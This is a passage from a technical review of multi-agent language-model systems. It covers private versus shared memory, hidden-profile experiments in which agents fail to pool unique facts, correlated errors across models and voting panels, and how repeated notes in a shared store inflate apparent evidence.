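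None of these figures measures what the agents knew. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the memory itself, such as how redundant or outdated its contents were. Private stores may have helped because the agents specialised, or because each agent searched a smaller store with less irrelevant material.

### Building a memory for each role

The main objection to the argument about erosion is that agents can read one store through different filters. MetaGPT's subscriptions, which select documents by role, are a simple example. Two later systems go further and write a separate memory for each role.

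*Intrinsic Memory Agents* (Yuen, Gomez Medina et al., 2025) describes a system whose agents take turns in a shared conversation, while each keeps a private form with headings such as "domain_expertise", "current_position" and "proposed_solution". After an agent speaks, a model updates its form using the agent's role, the old form and the agent's latest output. What other agents say therefore enters an agent's form only if that agent uses it in its own output. Before each turn, the system gives the agent the task description and its form, then as many recent messages as fit in its context.

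On a set of planning puzzles, this design earned an average reward of 0.0833, compared with 0.0601 for the best of six other memory designs and 0.0231 with no memory. These figures come from a single run with a small model. In the other test, eight agents designed a data pipeline for self-driving cars, and a language model scored the designs from 1 to 10. Over ten runs, the average scalability score rose from 5 to 7 and the average reliability score from 3.56 to 4.89, while token use rose by about a third.

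In the design test, Yuen and colleagues compared agents that had private forms with agents that had none. A single shared form might have helped just as much, by keeping early decisions in view after the messages had dropped out of the context. The paper states that the agents' interpretations diverge as the conversation goes on, but the experiments measure only rewards, the judge's scores, and the length and cost of the conversations.

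LatentMem is a better test of the objection, because all its agents draw on one store. The store holds trajectories, which are raw records of earlier runs with each agent's inputs and outputs. When a question comes in, the system retrieves the most similar trajectories $T_q$ (in the main experiments, just one). A small trained network called the composer then combines them with the role description $\gamma_k$ of each agent:

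$$m_k = \sigma_\phi(\gamma_k, T_q)$$

The system appends the result $m_k$, a set of eight vectors, to the agent's input in place of text. To train the composer, the system runs the team several times on the same question and compares each run's reward with the average. It then adjusts the composer to make the team more likely to repeat what it did in the better runs. Training does not change the agents' own models.

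With the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and the AutoGen framework, LatentMem raised the average score on six benchmarks from 53.61 without memory to 62.75. The best competing memory system reached 56.09. When Fu and colleagues removed the role descriptions, so that every agent received identical vectors, the score on KodCode, a programming test, fell by 2.30 points with AutoGen and by 6.45 with MacNet, a more complex framework. LatentMem's full gains on that test were 8.40 and 8.50 points, so the role descriptions account for about a quarter of the gain with AutoGen and three quarters with MacNet.

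This is the most direct evidence that different filters on one store can be useful, but it is weaker evidence that the agents knew different things. Fu and colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions and found that the vectors for two roles formed separate clusters. The role description is one of the composer's inputs, so the vectors could differ even if they carried the same facts. Every agent's memory came from the same trajectory, so the agents had different readings of the same record, including any mistakes it contained.

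A study could measure specialisation itself by periodically testing each agent alone on the same set of facts and skills, and counting those that only one agent has. None of these three studies did this.

### When only one member knows

A team that divides its knowledge also has to make sure that facts held by only one member inform its decisions. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced an experiment called the hidden profile to study this problem. Everyone in a group receives some common information that favours a wrong option. Each member also receives information that nobody else has, and the group can identify the right option only by combining these separate pieces.

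Human groups are bad at pooling information that only some members have. They keep returning to what everyone already knows, which reinforces their first preference. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a meta-analysis of 25 years of studies on this problem. It found that groups discussed shared information much more than unique information, and were much less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts.

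Duplicated knowledge gets more discussion partly because more members can bring it up. Suppose each member who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. If four members know it, the chance that at least one mentions it is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. This difference arises even if nobody prefers to discuss duplicated knowledge.

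*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested whether language models have the same problem. In one of its tasks, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

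Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of people and to groups of agents running GPT-4.1. Before discussion, 12.5% of the people's answers were right, and discussion raised this to 38.5%. People who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4%. The agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, and agents that had all the facts from the start reached 73.3%. Discussion helped both, but the agents closed a smaller share of the gap between their score before discussion and the score with all the facts.

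The full benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. Across 15 models, agents with the information divided among them scored 30.1%, while single agents with all of it scored 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, and GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Most of the tasks were selected because GPT-4.1 could solve them with all the facts but rarely without them, so the benchmark measures how well teams cope with hidden profiles, not how often these occur in ordinary work. Newer models have not removed the gap. Babu and colleagues report 43.1% for a team running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, and 95.4% for the same model with all the facts.

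Larger groups gained less from discussion. It added 34.8 percentage points in groups of three and 0.6 in groups of seven, although the larger groups worked on different tasks. With GPT-4.1, accuracy rose as discussions lengthened to 15 rounds but fell at 20.

Groups of agents may also fail slightly differently from groups of people. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) used the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, and tracked the cards that only one member had initially picked. Human groups almost always mentioned these cards early in the discussion, while groups of agents often never mentioned them, apparently because a majority had already settled on another answer. These cards were members' own guesses rather than facts given to them, so the task only loosely matches a hidden profile.

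### What helped

Li and colleagues tried several remedies on 18 of the tasks.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once every fact was in the conversation, the agents nearly always chose correctly, so they failed mainly by not mentioning facts they held. Summaries may have done little for GPT-4.1 because they can only repeat what an agent has already said. In the exchange method, each agent spends two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Unlike full disclosure, this method could work for agents that each hold thousands of entries.

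Instructing agents to share all information helped less, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy to 46.7% in a test on three tasks. In the same test, telling one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Scores are comparable only within one experiment, because Gemini scored 88.9% in ordinary discussion here but 17.3% on the 18 tasks above.

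Babu and colleagues let a controller steer the discussion. After every message, each agent reports how likely it considers each answer. The controller estimates how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether they are becoming confident too early. It then chooses a request. For example, it may ask the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer, or the agent that has spoken least to provide a fact nobody has mentioned. The best controller averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, against 26% when the agents took turns.

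The two figures may not cover the same tasks, because the controller's accuracies are consistent with a test on 45 tasks and those for turn-taking with a test on all 65. Even if all of turn-taking's successes had been among those 45, its accuracy on them would have been below 40%, so most of the improvement is probably real. It requires extra computation, because the system tries out each possible request in a simulated branch of the discussion before choosing one. When Babu and colleagues removed the requests one at a time, accuracy fell most without the one that asks a quiet agent to share its facts.

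A similar step may have helped people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three worked on a hiring decision with a hidden profile. A language model summarised the discussion, encouraged quieter members, and argued the other side when a group agreed early. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, though the study does not show which of the three steps was responsible.

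Agents also have to pass on the right kind of information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking an order for a connector that comes in two equally common types. One agent knows which type the customer wanted, and the other knows which type arrived. If each agent reports only its estimate that the order is correct, both say 50% whatever they have seen, and the team learns nothing. If they report the types, the team can tell for certain whether the order is correct. In a test with 60 similar orders, which also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 right answers, and passing on the facts gave 60.

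A directory of who knows what is useful because it lets an agent ask for one fact instead of receiving everything. Chu and Shen tested this with one agent that held a table of up to 64 entries and another that needed a single entry. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the team answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent asked first. When the first agent had to send what it could without knowing the question, the team answered 74 correctly. The advantage disappeared once a compact code let the whole table fit into the message. It also depended on the model. In a smaller test with Gemma, the agent that was supposed to ask left out the question in 32 of 50 cases.

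Agents don't have to disclose facts to each other if software automatically writes those facts into a shared store, as it does with the trip-planning team's notebook. Only the agent that makes the decision has to read the store, so the specialists can keep separate memories.

If the store can't keep every fact, keeping the ones that most agents mention would repeat the bias of the discussion. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) concludes that choosing facts for their rarity or their relevance to the topic isn't safe either, because a group's decision depends on the balance of evidence that the memory leaves for each option. It also warns against presenting the number of agents that stated a fact as evidence for it when their sources are not independent.

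## Correlated errors and how to measure them

When several agents give the same answer, how much to trust it depends on whether they tend to make errors together. Errors are correlated if they occur together more often than they would if the agents erred independently. Suppose two agents answer the same 100 questions and each gets 10 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question. If both are wrong on eight, something is making them fail together, such as a false entry that both have read or a gap in the training of the model they both run on.

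Agreement is a poor sign of correlated errors, because accurate agents agree mostly by being right. When the two agents share one error, they are both right on 81 questions, and when they share eight, they are both right on 88. Counting only how often the agents agree would therefore show a small change, even though shared errors have increased eightfold.

A high error rate is a different problem from correlated errors. If two agents each get 40 of 100 questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 16 of them. Two far more accurate agents might each get only five wrong, but the same five. If they also give the same wrong answers, comparing their answers will never reveal a mistake.

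### Putting a number on it

Researchers who use multiple-choice tests often take the questions that two models both got wrong and count how often the models chose the same wrong option. If there are three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. This measure shows whether models share particular mistakes, but not how often they fail on the same questions, because it ignores every question that at least one of them got right.

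Pairwise correlation fills that gap. It records each answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If agents $i$ and $j$ have error rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, and both are wrong with probability $p_{ij}$, then:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

The result is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents fail on exactly the same questions. For the agents with eight shared errors, it is 0.78. The formula doesn't take into account what the wrong answers were, so two agents that give the same wrong answers get the same score as two that give different wrong answers to the same questions.

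The effective number converts $\rho$ into a number of votes. Suppose there are $n$ agents, each agent's errors have variance $v$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of size $\rho v$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[nv + n(n-1)\rho v\right] = \frac{v}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out, this variance approaches $\rho v$ rather than zero as agents are added. The average of $m$ independent votes would have variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number:

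$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For a large team this approaches $1/\rho$, which no number of agents can exceed.

| Agents | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.4$ | $\rho = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

A similar calculation can count independent sources of evidence instead of votes.

### What one false entry does to a vote

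Suppose nine agents answer questions using a shared store. On one question in ten, the store contains a false entry that all nine retrieve and repeat. On the other questions, each agent errs independently with probability 0.1.

Each agent's error rate is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. Two agents both err with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.109$, compared with 0.036 if their errors were independent. This gives a correlation of about 0.47, so the effective number of independent agents among the nine is about 1.9.

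A majority of the nine agents is wrong whenever the store is wrong, and otherwise only if at least five agents make a mistake, which happens about 0.09% of the time. The team's error rate is therefore about 10.1%. Nine independent agents with the same individual error rate of 19% would produce a wrong majority only 1.6% of the time. Adding agents cannot bring the team's rate below 10% while the false entries remain in the store.

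Voting still nearly halves the error rate, because it removes the agents' individual slips. Almost all the remaining errors come from false entries in the store. If the operator switched to agents that slipped half as often, the majority would still be wrong on 10% of questions. Halving the number of questions with a false entry would reduce that to about 5%.

With the better agents, the correlation would also rise, from 0.47 to 0.66, although the team would be no worse than before. The agents would make fewer individual errors, so a larger proportion of the remaining errors would be shared. A rise in correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that something new is making the agents fail together.

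The correlation and the error rate together do not determine how well voting works. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a different model of shared failure, in which all agents have the same outcome, right or wrong, with probability $\rho$ and otherwise act independently. In another possible model, a third of the questions are misleading. Each agent independently gets these wrong 57% of the time and answers all the rest correctly. In every row of the table below, a single agent is wrong 19% of the time, and the correlation is about 0.47 in every row but the first.

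| How the errors arise | Majority of 9 wrong | Very large majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.6% | Almost never |
| All agents share one outcome 47% of the time | 9.8% | 9% |
| A false entry affects a tenth of questions | 10.1% | 10% |
| A third of questions mislead most agents | 22% | 33% |

On misleading questions, nine agents do worse than one, and a larger team does worse still, because a single agent sometimes answers correctly but the majority of a large team almost never does. To tell misleading questions apart from others, an operator has to look at how many agents failed on each question, since the average correlation doesn't show the difference.

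### The experiment with 27 programs

Engineers worried about shared errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. Engineers hope that different authors will make different mistakes. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never fail at once.

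Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

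Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited.

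The paper prompted a years-long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that the programmers had worked too casually, that the programs were too small and poorly tested, and that their own, more disciplined experiments had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments that reported failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because programs with different faults can fail on the same input. A later NASA study of 20 programs, in which Kelly took part, also rejected independence.

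That reply gives one side of the argument, but its statistical point is sound. It also shows that both sides had a defensible position. On average, voting among three of the 27 programs reduced the failure rate from about 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000. Given the individual failure rates, programs that failed independently would have reached about 1 in a million. Voting therefore helped a great deal, but anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

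Knight and Leveson said they had never advised against N-version programming altogether, only against relying on it for extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, went further and argued that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently when reliability must be that high. In 2005 Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still described fault correlation as a matter of debate.

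Coding agents have made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They used the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller. Programs by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

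Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend voting, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other programs averaged about 173. Voting helped much less against the geometric mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

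### Models err together before they share any memory

None of the coding agents in these tests read from a common store, so a shared store cannot explain why they failed together. Studies that ask models questions directly, without agents or memory, also find correlated errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest collection of models. They took existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one hosted by Hugging Face and the other by Stanford's Helm project, and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

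| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared these with ratings they made themselves for 450 of the résumé-job pairs. The models' deviations from the human ratings were strongly correlated here too, at about 0.65 between models of average accuracy from different companies.

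Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where known, architecture. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. Better models may also no longer make the simple mistakes that vary from model to model, so the questions they still get wrong are those with a particularly plausible wrong answer.

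Shared errors also distort how models grade one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, weaker models scored too high, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the first model had made the same mistake.

Some of these shared errors may be errors in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that also appears on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and they cannot account for thousands of shared errors. But they show that when nearly all models disagree with an answer key, that is sometimes a reason to check the key.

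*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates agents' random errors from the errors they share. Its agents roughly estimated unknown quantities. For agents on the same model, answers to a given question varied almost independently around their average, with correlations between -0.01 and 0.03. But that average was often wrong, and different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.83 depending on the question set. Averaging 30 unbiased, independent answers would have reduced the error by 57% to 85%, but debate between the agents improved on a single agent by only 2% to 8%. Removing questions with doubtful answer keys made little difference.

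This resembles the misleading questions above. Agents can answer separately, and their answers can even vary independently in the statistical sense, while the bias of their shared model shifts all the answers towards the same wrong value.

### Nine judges and fifteen lawyers

Developers often ask a panel of models to judge a piece of work, expecting models from different companies to correct one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

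The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. With this value, the formula above gives 2.18 effective votes for the nine models, and a ceiling of about 2.6 for any number of similar ones. Effective votes measure variance, so the panel was not necessarily exactly as accurate as two independent models. To estimate the loss in accuracy, Kohli simulated models that made the same kinds of errors at the same rates on easy, medium and hard items, but voted independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time and the real one 72%.

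All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent voting would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Using models from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.389 between models from different families and about 0.44 within a family, and each of the three most closely correlated pairs of models came from two different companies.

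The main difficulty with this test is that people often disagree about such sentences. If the models share a broader idea of contradiction than most people have, Kohli's method will count a shared error wherever they apply it. Wrong answers of "contradiction" made up about half of the confusions on items that all nine models got wrong. But the result was about the same on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a model chooses the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance. The effective number there was 1.99.

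Kohli also reports that the best single model matched or beat the panel on every dataset. On the main test, the best model scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. The average model scored 67.5%, so the vote still helped anyone who did not know which model to pick.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help.

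Voting was more accurate than choosing a model at random, since the average model scored 74.6%. But it helped much less than it would have if the models had failed independently. A majority of 15 independent models with that average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. The vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, the same weight as the strongest, which would lower a panel's accuracy even without correlated errors.

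At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence that the models collectively "know" the answers, which is how Manrique and colleagues interpret it. Each question had four options, so if 15 people had guessed at random, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time.

Correlations this high also appear outside exams. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models from different companies decided how bets on real events had turned out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

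### How much a shared store adds

When agents run on the same model and read the same memory store, both can cause them to make the same errors. The correlations above come mostly from the models. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula that shows how one could calculate the additional correlation from sharing a store.

Suppose each agent reports a figure that it has read in some source. The report is off by the source's own error, with variance $\sigma^2$, plus the agent's error in reading it, with variance $\nu^2$. Agents on the same model tend to misread in the same way, so their reading errors have correlation $\gamma$. If all the agents read the same source, the correlation between their total errors is:

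$$\rho_{\text{shared}} = \frac{\sigma^2 + \gamma\nu^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}$$

If each agent had its own source, with independent errors of the same size, the $\sigma^2$ in the numerator would disappear, so the shared source adds $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\nu^2)$ to the correlation. When the two kinds of error are equally large and $\gamma$ is 0.4, the correlation is 0.2 with separate sources and 0.7 with a shared one, and the ceiling on the effective number falls from 5 to 1.4. As the agents read more accurately, the store accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors.

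If one model wrote all the private stores from the same web pages, their errors won't be independent, and keeping the stores separate will help less than the formula suggests. A shared store can also remove common errors. If every copy of a model makes the same factual error, one correct entry that they all read could correct them all.

To measure how much shared memory contributes to correlated errors, an experiment could give agents on the same model first private and then shared memory, and compare how often they err together. No published experiment appears to have done this, though several have come close. Wu and colleagues compared private, shared and hybrid memory on one model, but they scored the team's joint output, so their results don't show whether individual agents made the same mistakes.

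*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) also kept the model fixed and changed only the store. Each of two agents needed a value that its partner held. With GPT-6 Astra, the pairs succeeded in 49 of 50 trials when they shared a store and in none of 50 when their stores were private. The task was impossible without a shared store, so the result shows that sharing can be necessary but provides no evidence about correlated errors.

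In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) varied what six agents remembered about which teammates had been useful. The memory changed whom the agents consulted, but its effect on the accuracy of their answers remained uncertain. However, the agents remembered facts about each other rather than claims that could be false for everyone.

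The most relevant measurements come from agents that exchange messages rather than share a memory. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compared agents that answered separately with agents that passed their answers along a chain or debated them. Chains and debates often made the agents more likely to succeed or fail together. The correlations were much stronger on the factual questions in TriviaQA and TruthfulQA than on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Reading an entry in shared memory may affect agents much as reading a teammate's message does, but an entry can also reach agents that took no part in the discussion.

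A direct test would compare agents with private stores to agents with a shared store, giving each agent the same number of false entries in both cases. The false entries would concern different questions for different agents in the private stores, but the same questions for all agents in the shared one. Each agent's error rate should then stay about the same, and any rise in correlation would come from the overlap. The researchers would also have to record each agent's answer before any discussion or vote. If they ran the test once with a single model and once with several, they could see whether a shared store cancels out any independence gained from mixing models.

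## When repetition is mistaken for evidence

Correlations between errors describe how agents fail over many questions. An agent answering one question from six retrieved notes has to estimate how much evidence those particular notes provide.

Suppose a planner searches the store to find out whether PolarDB handles about 2,000 queries per second. Five notes support that figure, but all five trace back to one benchmark report on a version of the database that the vendor has since replaced. A sixth note comes from a tester agent that ran its own benchmark last week and measured 1,200.

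The five notes form what *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a false majority, which is apparent majority support from entries with a common source. The claim itself may still be true. If the new version were exactly as fast as the old one, the five notes would be right, but they would still amount to one source.

Two pieces of evidence are independent with respect to a claim if, for somebody who already knows whether the claim is true, seeing one doesn't help predict the other. Without the condition about already knowing the truth, two careful benchmarks of the same database would count as dependent, because both measure the same speed and so usually agree. The five notes are not independent, because even somebody who knew PolarDB's true speed could predict the second note from the first.

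### How notes come to depend on one another

Notes can become dependent in several ways, and each leaves a different trace. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), for example, distinguishes copied notes from notes correlated because of the agents' prompts.

| Link between the notes | Example | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied source | Two agents read the same benchmark report | The document that each note cites |
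| Shared prompt | Every agent's instructions describe PolarDB as the fast option | The instructions |
| Shared tool | Two agents run separate tests with a script that counts failed queries as completed | The name and version of the script |
| Restated entry | An agent retrieves a note and saves the figure again in its own words | The log of retrievals, in part |

A shared tool is easy to miss because both agents did real work and their notes cite different runs. A retrieval log only partly records restatement because it lists the entries an agent retrieved, not which of them it relied on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this gap in their own test store in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*.

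Restatement can also lead to more restatement. If the planner accepts the majority's figure and saves it as part of a decision, the next agent will find six notes supporting it instead of five, although nobody has measured anything new.

Summaries make it harder to see that reports share a source. Giving a reviewer access to the original material may not be enough to solve this. In a test with a shared feed of reports, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that agents accepted rumours more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the reports.

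### The multiplication that goes wrong

Bayes' rule combines evidence using likelihood ratios. A report's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose an agent would write a supporting note 80% of the time if PolarDB handled 2,000 queries per second, and 20% of the time if it didn't. The note's ratio is 4. Suppose also that the tester's contradicting note is equally strong evidence against the claim, with a ratio of 1/4.

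If the planner starts with even odds and multiplies by the ratio of every note, it gets:

$$4^5 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 256$$

Odds of 256 to 1 mean a 99.6% probability that the claim is true. If the planner counts sources instead, it has one report for the claim and one test against it, so the odds remain even, at $4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the notes are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. Let $H$ be the claim and $E_1$ and $E_2$ the first two notes. After the planner has counted $E_1$, the correct factor for $E_2$ is:

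$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg H)}$$

For independent notes, $E_1$ drops out of both probabilities and the factor is 4. But if the second agent copies the first note, it will write the same thing whether the claim is true or false. Both probabilities are then 1, so the factor is 1, and the copy should leave the odds unchanged. The planner mistakenly uses 4 again for each of the four copies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise notes that any number of perfectly correlated votes have the weight of one vote.

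Real agents may copy some claims and check others. Suppose each of the four later agents has a 20% chance of checking the claim independently and otherwise copies the first note. Each of their notes then multiplies the odds by $(0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.8)/(0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2)$, or about 1.14, and the final odds are 1.7 to 1. If they check half the time, the factor is 1.5 and the final odds are about 5 to 1. The final odds depend heavily on how often agents check, which a store rarely records.

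Even when counted correctly, the two sources tie only if they have the same strength, and a report on an old version should probably count for less than a test of the current one. With a likelihood ratio of 2 for the report and 1/10 for the test, the odds would be 5 to 1 against the claim.

### Whether models count copies

Language models don't do this calculation when they read six notes, so experiments are needed to measure how much they overcount. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, with each fact attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference. Additional training reduced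 the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, changed only how the evidence was divided into records. With four small open models, splitting a 160-word record from one source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

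Part of this effect came from formatting, since four records also have more headers and labels than one. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same number of slots, labels and tokens, the effect kept its direction in every comparison but shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points. In another test, they wrote four product texts in different genres from one marketing brief. Putting these texts in four records instead of one raised three models' support for the product and lowered Mistral-7B's. The number of records does affect models' responses, but the effect varies too much for an operator to correct it with one fixed discount.

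*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that successive messages moved a model's answer by less than the sum of their separate effects. The paper's proposed explanation is that the receiver gives its earlier beliefs less than full weight when a new message arrives. In the arithmetic tests, that weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the receiver discounts copies.

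If a weight of 0.5 applied at every step, five supporting notes would produce odds of about 15 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1. Five genuine benchmarks would produce the same odds, so the weight would reduce the effect of repetition but also cause the model to undervalue real confirmation.

### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

When nobody has recorded where notes came from, an operator can sometimes use the data to work out who copied whom. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), developed a method for websites that copy from each other without attribution. In their example, five sources list where database researchers work. Source A is right about everyone, while D and E copied from C and introduced some changes.

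| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

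A simple majority vote gives the wrong affiliations for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Sources A and B agree on three researchers, and all three shared values are true, which is what two well-informed sources would produce even if they worked independently. C and E agree on four researchers, but three of their shared values are false. Each researcher has one true affiliation and many possible false ones, so two sources that make mistakes independently will rarely choose the same wrong answer.

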